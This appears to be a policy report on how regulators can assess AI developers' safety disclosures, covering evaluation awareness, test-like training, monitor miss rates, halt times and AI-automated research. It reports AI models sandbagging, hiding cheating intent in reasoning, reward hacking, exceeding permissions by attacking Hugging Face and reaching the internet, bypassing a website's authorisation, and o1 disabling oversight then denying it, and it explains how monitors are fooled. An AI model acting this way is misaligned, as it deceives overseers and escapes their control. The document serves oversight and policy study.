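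OpenAI tried to allow for test awareness in its coding simulation by leaving out every task in which Astra or its predecessor had mentioned that it might be in a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. That is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic found in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model didn't always mention that it was aware of being tested.

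Misbehaviour can be harmful even when the model thinks the situation is fake. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered whether the situation was fake, and UK AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking something outside their task.

For each test that supports an important conclusion, a developer should disclose how often the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested and how the developer measured this. It should report results separately for runs with and without those signs, and describe what happened when it changed the model's beliefs about the test. If the developer has data from real use, it should compare them with the test results. It should also say whether anything in training could have discouraged the model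 from writing about tests, because that might lower the measured rate of awareness without making the model less aware.

A common measure of how well models recognise that they are being tested would help regulators compare companies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides one for any test built on Inspect, a widely used testing tool. It also measures how easy each test is to recognise, so a regulator could give less weight to a result that shows no problems if most models recognise the test.

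Some models may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, OpenAI admits in the Astra card that it would probably fail to catch the model doing this covertly. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks them.

### Training that resembles the test

Even a model that doesn't recognise a test may do well on it because its training included similar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using three fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

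The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas like those in the test, in which the assistant had behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, it fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits of other situations.

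Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on data in which an assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas but took no action itself. This produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a separate audit. How well the model handled other situations apparently depended less on how often it had practised the right choice than on whether it had learned the reasons for it.

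Anthropic had already released two models with the weaker kind of training, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They are the only models it sells that were trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Someone who saw only its blackmail score would have thought it was safer than it was.

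The main experiments show that a developer can bring a model's failure rate on a test close to zero by training on that test, without making the model much safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason and because it makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. These experiments involved older Claude models and one family of tests, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and tests.

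A test report should therefore disclose how closely the training resembled the test. It isn't enough to ask whether the developer trained on the test itself, because Anthropic could have answered no about those 10,000 transcripts. The regulator needs an answer on a scale, such as this one:

| What the training included | What a good score suggests about other situations |
|---|---|
| The test itself | Almost nothing |
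| Many similar scenarios with the same right answer | Little |
| Penalties for the same kind of behaviour in different tasks | Something |
| Nothing closely related to the test | More, though one test is still a small sample |

By this scale, OpenAI's honeypot result belongs in the third row. The company didn't build honeypots into Astra's training to match the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It built two other tests only after training had finished. In one, Astra never tried to get round a second model's decision to block a command as unsafe, while its predecessor tried in 5% of runs. In the other, Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" error and looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. These results suggest real improvement, but a 19% failure rate, even in mostly low-stakes situations, is hard to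 describe as "no concerning behaviour".

OpenAI first published the card on 3 September and clarified on 9 September how the tests related to training. A regulator that wanted this information before release would have to require it.

Even a test written after training can closely copy the training scenarios, perhaps without its writer knowing. A regulator could ask the developer to search its training data for the examples most similar to a sample of test questions and hand over both. It could also ask whether staff had used the test to choose between training methods, since doing so repeatedly can fit a model to a test that never appeared in its training data.

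### Two system cards and a reporting standard

A detailed standard already exists for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote the standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist includes most of the items at the start of this section. It also includes a comparison with human performance, the uncertainty in each score, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

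McCaslin and colleagues say model reports often omit basic details of how developers ran their tests and how the results informed their judgements. Some reports include only results with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. The STREAM reporting standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could fully describe a poor test and still meet it. It would also need additions for alignment tests, because its checklist leaves out evaluation awareness and how closely training resembled the test.

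The table compares the Astra and Mythos 5.2 system cards on two of STREAM's points, decisive results and disagreements, and on two others, outside testing and evaluation awareness.

| What a reader would want | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A result that would have changed the conclusion | The text of the alignment section gives no failure rate that would have delayed release | Unclear for biology, according to Mowshowitz |
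| Outside testing | UK AISI and Apollo | UK AISI and METR |
| Disagreement or doubt about the results | Yes, including Apollo's view that its own results show little | Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness lowers its confidence |
| Effect of evaluation awareness | A comparison that leaves out runs with written signs of it | Little or no estimate, according to cheema |

Anthropic's method of measuring awareness is more thorough because it can detect awareness that the model never writes down. OpenAI did more to check whether awareness changed its results. A good card would repeat OpenAI's comparison using Anthropic's internal measurements.

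OpenAI was also unusually open about the limits of outside testing. It reported that Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. But in the card's overview, OpenAI says that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor. The evidence supports that comparison fairly well for the situations OpenAI tested. It doesn't show that Astra is aligned enough for the work people will give it. Showing that would require a standard that doesn't depend on the previous model.

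In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in which models broke out of cybersecurity tests. Disclosing an unfavourable change like this makes a report more credible. But Anthropic was responding to these incidents rather than to test scores, so a regulator should ask which scores, if any, would also have led it to raise the estimate.

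### What the public can see

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, mainly because publishing them could help people misuse a model. Developers would instead give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would then add a statement to the report.

Another problem with alignment tests is that future models may learn about them from published reports. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have appeared in that training. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that developers filter details of specific tests and oversight methods out of the training data for potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and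 wants more experiments before making formal recommendations.

Filtering would help only with models whose developers do it, so some details of a test should stay confidential while it is in use. Most of the numbers can be public, because a result such as Apollo's 17 failures in 10,000 runs is of little use to an attacker or a model.

| Subject | Public | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version tested, and how it differs from the released one | Technical record of the differences |
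| Test design | Purpose, number of scenarios and trials, effort, tools and safeguards | Full prompts, and the position of any honeypots |
| Pass mark | The failing score | Dated test plan, filed before testing |
| Grading | Who or what graded the runs, and the measured error rate | Full grading instructions |
| Dropped or repeated tests | Number and reasons | Complete results |
| Transcripts | Edited examples, and full ones from retired tests | A random sample of full transcripts |
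| Evaluation awareness | Rate, method and effect on results | Details that made the test recognisable |
| Similarity to training | Position on a common scale | The most similar training examples |

The regulator should choose the random sample of transcripts itself, since a developer could otherwise pick the most flattering ones. In the EU, developers could put the confidential material in the full model report they already send to the AI Office. They would have to send the test plan separately, before testing starts.

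## Which facts about training, monitoring and internal use matter?

Most model reports describe models that a company is about to release. But staff may use a model for months before then, and some models are never released, including the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. To judge these models, an outsider needs to know how the developer trained them, how well it monitors them and what it lets them do.

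### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the launch, after the Wall Street Journal broke the news earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI had intended to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

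The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so OpenAI didn't have to publish one for Astra. Under such a rule, the public may see test results only for models that pass, even though a failure is better evidence of how training can go wrong.

Staff can also keep using a model after the company cancels its launch. A regulator would want to know how long OpenAI's staff had worked with GPT-6.1 Astra, what systems the model could access, whether they kept using it after September, and whether OpenAI trained other models on its output.

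If companies had to report every cancelled launch, some might lower their standards and release a model to avoid the report. A reporting duty that began with internal use would remove this incentive, because the developer would owe the same report whether or not the model later met its standards for release.

OpenAI has supported an even earlier starting point. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on its framework.

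In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that companies hadn't been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

### What California receives every three months

SB 53 does cover internal use through a separate duty. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

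The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. A developer on the standard schedule would have sent about three by early December 2026, but none appears to have become public, so outsiders can't tell whether companies send two paragraphs or fifty pages.

Either could comply, because the law requires a summary of the developer's assessment but doesn't list what the assessment must contain. A developer could also leave out that a model hid failed experiments from researchers, if the developer judged that this couldn't cause enough harm to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

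If developers report quarterly, a model could also be in use inside a company for nearly three months before California learned of it. SB 53 calls for written updates "as appropriate", so the state could encourage developers to send one whenever a new model gets access to company systems.

To show what the summaries should contain, the table compares, for each subject, a disclosure that a careless developer could easily supply with one that it could supply only by doing the work, admitting a problem or lying.

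| Subject | Easy for a careless developer | Hard for a careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A document describing the values it wants the model to have | The share of high-scoring training attempts that turned out, on inspection, to involve cheating |
| Monitoring | A statement that automated systems monitor its models around the clock | The share of planted misconduct that its monitors missed last quarter |
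| Internal use | A policy of giving agents only the access they need | A dated list of what agents can change without human approval, and how many agents have each permission |

### What did training reward?

An automated grader usually scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and it can reward behavior the developer doesn't want. For example, if the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, a model that tampers with the tests can score as well as one that fixes the program.

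A regulator could therefore ask for an audit of the rewards. The developer would take a random sample of high-scoring attempts, have people check how the model earned each score, and report how many involved cheating. If 30 of 1,000 sampled attempts involved cheating, a training run with ten million high-scoring attempts probably rewarded cheating about 300,000 times. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. A routine audit might have caught this earlier.

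A rate above zero wouldn't prove that the model was unsafe, and careful reviewers will find more than careless ones, as with incident counts. The developer should therefore explain how it checked the attempts and what it changed as a result.

Developers also write down what they want a model to value. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. Outsiders can compare such a document with how the model behaves. The document alone doesn't show whether training worked, because a company whose training had gone badly wrong could publish the same text.

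A regulator would learn more from the differences between the public document and internal practice. It could ask for any instruction or training objective that applied to an internal model but isn't in the public document. The answer should include research models with some safeguards switched off, as in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Most differences will have an ordinary explanation, but a developer that can't list them doesn't know what its staff have told its models to do.

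### Can a monitor trust the model's written reasoning?

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. A monitor that reads the reasoning can use such statements only if models keep writing them down.

Training can stop a model from revealing its intentions in its reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating.

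Training can greatly weaken clean reasoning as evidence that a model is behaving well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a misbehaving model reveals its plan in its reasoning 80% of the time and a well-behaved model never writes anything suspicious. Clean reasoning is then 20% as likely from a misbehaving model as from a well-behaved one, so seeing it would lower a 20% suspicion of misbehaviour to about 5%. If training has taught misbehaving models to reveal their plans only 10% of the time, clean reasoning is 90% as likely from a misbehaving model, and seeing it would lower the suspicion only to about 18%. A regulator could not tell from the transcripts alone which case applied.

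Regulators can usefully ask a developer in what share of training attempts the score depended on the model's written reasoning, whether on purpose or by mistake. To answer, engineers would have to check what each grader could see, and they might find that a grader meant to judge only the final answer had also been given the reasoning. Asking whether the developer meant to train the model to hide its reasoning is less useful, because the developer could truthfully say no without discovering such a mistake.

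The developer should also disclose whether it used its monitors' alerts to train the model. If it did, a fall in alerts could mean that the model behaves better or that it has become better at avoiding alerts. OpenAI addresses this problem in part of *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which discusses monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to obscure their behavior or evade detection.

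Companies can have good reasons to train a model's reasoning, such as keeping it readable or leaving out dangerous information, so a regulator shouldn't treat the practice as misconduct. But it should put less weight on reasoning that shows no problems when the model was trained this way, and ask what other evidence the monitors use.

### How much does the monitoring catch?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

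monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that outside evaluators examine specific claims about a developer's monitors. These include claims that the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a rogue model, and that people can trust the monitors themselves. Trust is an issue because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor built from the model it watches may have the same blind spots.

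In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI voluntarily gave a fairly specific account of how widely it monitors its frontier models. It monitors them in almost all internal and external uses, and in every internal use where the model has tools, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An inspector could check this against the company's logs, and should also ask for a list of the exceptions, since the Hugging Face attack began in tests that OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover.

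High coverage is of little use if the monitors miss most of what they examine. A developer can measure the miss rate by planting realistic examples of misconduct and counting how many the monitors fail to flag. The chance of noticing a typical case is then:

chance of noticing = coverage × (1 − miss rate)

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity examined | 99% | 70% |
| Planted cases missed | 40% | 10% |
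| Chance of noticing a typical case | 59% | 63% |

A report that gave only coverage would make Developer A look much safer. But Developer B is slightly more likely to notice misconduct, assuming misconduct is equally common in the activity each developer doesn't examine.

To interpret the miss rate, the regulator also needs to know how many cases were planted and how they were chosen. If monitors miss 5 of 50 planted cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. A developer could also get a flattering result by planting only obvious cases, so the regulator should know who wrote them and whether they resembled real incidents. OpenAI says it tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people or models attack the system. A company with poor monitors could list similar tests but would struggle to produce good results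 from them. The test cases should stay confidential, like the details of other tests still in use.

### From the alert to the halt

Someone still has to act on an alert. Suppose a company's models run a million sessions a week and the monitors wrongly flag one session in a thousand. Staff receive 1,000 false alarms a week, plus a few real cases. If they can check only 500 alerts a week, the queue grows by more than 500 every week. After two months, a new alert could wait about two months for review if staff took them in order. Regulators could therefore usefully require companies to disclose the size of the queue and the age of its oldest serious alert. Both are easy to measure, and a company that ignores its alerts can keep them low only by deleting alerts or raising the threshold for new ones.

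Most of the delay in stopping a training job can come after a person has started checking it, as happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. A model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timings, reported by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

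In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output. The 35 seconds come from a delay in checking whether each job still has permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero.

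The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, so Control Room alone wouldn't have removed most of September's delay. At one action every ten seconds, an agent could take about 900 actions in two and a half hours but only three or four in 35 seconds. A regulator should ask for the total time from the first forbidden action to the halt, divided into detection, review, decision and shutdown. The total alone wouldn't show which step caused the delay, and without the total a company could advertise only its fastest step.

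The regulator should also ask who can order a job to stop. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test but advised that the test didn't have to stop. A useful answer would name the roles that can stop a job without a manager's approval, give the date of the latest unannounced drill, and list the occasions when staff considered a halt and decided against it. These details would be more useful than a general assurance that the security team can halt any job, which is easy to give.

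OpenAI also says that its strongest models, working in groups, continually test whether they can break out of the research environment. This is a more demanding test than reviewing the security controls on paper. The company has also said that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. A regulator would still need the results, including how many attempts the models made, how many got past a barrier, and how long each weakness stayed open. If no attempt got past a barrier, the regulator should ask whether the models were capable of finding a weakness.

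OpenAI's policy is to investigate every safeguard failure, even if harmless, and disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. In one published case, a model in training got past the authorisation on a government statistics website. A legal duty to disclose would matter most for cases the group decided to keep private.

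### What can the models do inside the company?

OpenAI runs its research models in isolated environments. Once a model is moved into internal deployment, it can reach the internet, staff Slack messages, source code and the company's infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and requires tests of alignment and monitorability before the move. Internal deployment is probably a better time for a developer to report to the regulator than public release.

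A list of permissions should distinguish between reading, changing and approving. A model that can read its successor's training code might leak it, while a model that can change the code could also corrupt the successor. If it can approve its own changes, people might not notice. The most important permissions to list are probably those that would let a model alter its own monitors or the evidence investigators would need after an incident. A company can produce an accurate list only if it has kept track of what its agents can actually do, whereas it can write a sensible access policy without knowing this.

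*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that misaligned internal agents or rogue employees could cause harm. The same permissions therefore matter for both misuse and alignment.

The number of agents matters because rare failures become common when many agents are running. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious breach on each task. A hundred agents doing ten tasks a day each would cause a breach about every 100 days, while 10,000 agents would cause about one a day. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

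Even this calculation may be too optimistic, since it assumes the agents act independently. Copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time, or work together as they did against Hugging Face. A useful report would state the largest number of agents that worked together during the quarter, whether they could communicate outside monitored channels, and how long they ran before a person checked their work.

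A regulator also needs to know roughly how much of a developer's research its models do. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Few companies have volunteered a figure like this. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which might be too generous to other Claude models or wrong about who made the important decisions.

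The trend is more reliable than the level if Anthropic used the same method throughout, because a constant bias would affect both months. To check the level, a regulator could choose a sample of projects and have independent researchers rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. It could also ask what "led" and "under human supervision" meant in each case, since a researcher might have approved every experiment or only read a summary.

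The share of a company's research led by its models shows how much safety depends on monitoring and limits on access. A high share doesn't mean the company is careless, since a company whose models lead 26% of its research under close supervision could be safer than one whose models lead 5% with no supervision. Regulators can best use the share to decide which company to question first, and how often.

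### The proposal to disclose AI's role in building AI

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring major developers to disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). DiMolfetta writes that the proposal would let the federal government examine this work more closely while Jay Clayton's federal task force shapes the government's relationship with developers (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

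In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a version of the idea in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would file confidential disclosures with the federal government every three months and whenever the automation of their research changed materially. The group reasoned that officials who set standards on a regular cycle could otherwise miss critical advances between reviews. Requiring a disclosure after each material change would help with this. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and an annual report could have missed the whole rise.

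There is a good case for companies telling someone outside how they use AI to automate AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* argues that automated research could improve dangerous capabilities so quickly that governments would recognise new threats too late to prepare. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, calls a report on companies' efforts to build self-improving AI "a rare look" at that work. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* asks for more openness about how much research companies automate, how they manage the risks and what incidents they have had.

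The harder of the two main objections is about measurement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see people using a new tool in work they still direct. The same week of work can support either description. Suppose a team's models complete 90 coding tasks that would each take a person an hour, while the researchers complete 10 tasks of ten hours each and choose all the experiments. The models have done 90% of the tasks, but only about 47% of the work measured in human hours, and have chosen none of the experiments.

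| How the company measures AI's share | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 90% |
| Hours a person would need | 47% |
| Choice of experiments | 0% |

A company could truthfully report any of these. If the law required companies to report only "how extensively" they used AI, one seeking investors might choose the 90%, one worried about regulation might choose the zero, and either could switch the next year.

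This is a reason to define the measures, but not a strong reason to give up on disclosure. The law could require all three figures and require companies to keep using the same method, or to recalculate earlier quarters when they change it. It could also require companies to report facts that don't depend on dividing credit between people and models, such as how long the longest research task was that a model completed without human help, how many changes to the training code went through without a person reading them, and whether a model chose the next experiment and could start it itself. A regulator could compare these answers from quarter to quarter, even though they wouldn't combine into one percentage.

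The other objection is that detailed figures could reveal a company's research methods or prompt its rivals to speed up, as figures on internal computing power could. Confidential filing, as in the August proposal, reduces both risks but leaves the public to rely on whatever companies volunteer.

One compromise would be to publish broad ranges, such as under 10%, 10% to 50% and over 50%, and give the regulator the underlying records. But competitors might still react if a developer moved into the top range. The public could learn more, with less risk of a race, from facts about safeguards, such as whether a person reviews every change a model makes to its successor's training.

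Regulators also need the expertise to interpret confidential figures. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. It also wants the centre to advise senior officials directly and write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI capabilities.

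## How can a regulator check what it is told?

A regulator that asks for the right figures may still receive inaccurate ones. Suppose a developer reports that its monitors examined 99% of its internal agents' work last quarter and that staff found two serious incidents. Those figures could be wrong because somebody lied, an engineer miscounted, or the company left out incidents it had labelled as tests. The table lists six ways to check the filing, roughly from weakest to strongest.

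| Method | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false statements | An invented figure, if the company fears exposure | Honest mistakes and vague wording |
| Comparison with other documents | A figure that conflicts with one given to investors or another agency | An error repeated in every document |
| Protected whistleblowers | A third incident that managers agreed not to count | Problems that no employee noticed or dared to report |
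| Outside audit | A miscount, or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | Records that the company didn't hand over |
| Direct testing | Monitors that miss obvious misconduct | What happened last quarter |
| Evaluators inside the company | A group of agents that nobody had thought to mention | Anything outside the agreed scope |

### Penalties and other documents

A fine deters a false statement only if the company thinks somebody will find out. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a company that sees a 5% chance of the state discovering and proving a lie faces an expected fine of at most $50,000. Penalties work best alongside the other methods, because better detection raises that chance. They do little to deter a claim such as "our monitoring is robust", which a state's lawyers could hardly prove false.

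Comparing documents takes little effort, because regulators already hold many of them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

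A factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI plausibly caused it, as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its stock-market filing that autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

The public sentence in August wasn't false, but it left out how close the company might be to the threshold. A regulator with both versions could have spotted the difference in an afternoon. Someone with only the public documents could have asked why investors received a stronger warning. Part of the reason may be that research had sped up in the meantime.

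### Employees who speak up

An employee can reveal something that isn't in any filing, such as a manager's decision to call an escape a test so that nobody had to report it. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It also bars them from using contracts to prevent these warnings. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

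SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training tasks and notices that they reward cheating might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken a law or regulation, and it may not have broken any even if its model behaves alarmingly.

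In the EU, people who work with a model's provider can report possible violations through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool. The European Commission has also opened a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, and says it treats reports confidentially. These companies may notice that a model behaves worse than documented, but they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

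A tip usually gives a regulator somewhere to look, but the regulator still needs records or other witnesses to prove the case. A lack of tips isn't very reassuring, because teams at AI companies can be small enough for managers to guess who spoke, and many employees own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

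Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from another public report.

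The survey had a serious weakness in that the lowest answer available to staff was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five participants had first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic followed up with them and said that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, since staff may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no (METR 2026, summary of the original review). METR expected the company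 to correct this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that wasn't in Anthropic's original risk report. METR's own tests suggested the model wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence. A regulator that asked only whether an independent reviewer accepted the conclusion would not have learned this.

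METR also had to leave much unconfirmed. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could say only that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for other kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate it. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report, either.

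The review began on 6 March and came out on 8 May. A regulator couldn't have used it to judge Anthropic's strongest system, Claude Mythos Preview, because it didn't cover that model.

### What different kinds of access allow

The February review consisted mostly of checking documents. Evaluators who work directly with a model can have different kinds of access, which support different conclusions.

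| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Give the model tasks and read its replies | That the model misbehaves in some situations, but not that it is safe in others |
| Reasoning traces | Also read what the model writes before it acts | Whether it openly planned to deceive or to do badly on purpose |
| Model weights | Retrain the model, examine its internal state and run tests in private | Whether it has hidden skills, or recognises tests without writing so |
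| Internal records | Read logs, training data, incident files and staff messages | Whether the company did what it claims |

Apollo Research had only the model's replies when it tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Apollo could show that, in one test, o1 disabled its oversight mechanism and then denied doing so. It asked o1 to summarise its own reasoning, but OpenAI warned that it wasn't clear whether these summaries were faithful, so Apollo could only guess at why o1 had acted this way.

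A year later, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning. An AI review of the reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR could rely on its results. These answers matter because training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

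An evaluator with internal records can check for omissions by drawing its own sample. Suppose a developer reports no serious misconduct, but it actually happens in one session out of 500. If an evaluator chooses 1,500 sessions at random and recognises misconduct when it sees it, the chance of finding at least one case is:

1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the developer chose the sessions, the calculation would mean nothing.

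Access to a developer's records doesn't necessarily include access to its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, that held about fifteen interviews. The team saw training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR could therefore estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but it couldn't test for itself whether the newest models were deceptive.

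The deeper access produced a less reassuring finding than the spring review had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Direct testing and Article 92

Testing can expose flaws in a safeguard that seems sound from its description. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic attacked the software that monitors the company's agents and was able to disable or fool it with modest effort. METR (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and that current models would therefore find the same attack very hard. An auditor who read only the company's description of its monitors would not have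 learned either of these facts.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so to judge whether the provider complies, if the documents it obtained under Article 91 aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand access through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses access.

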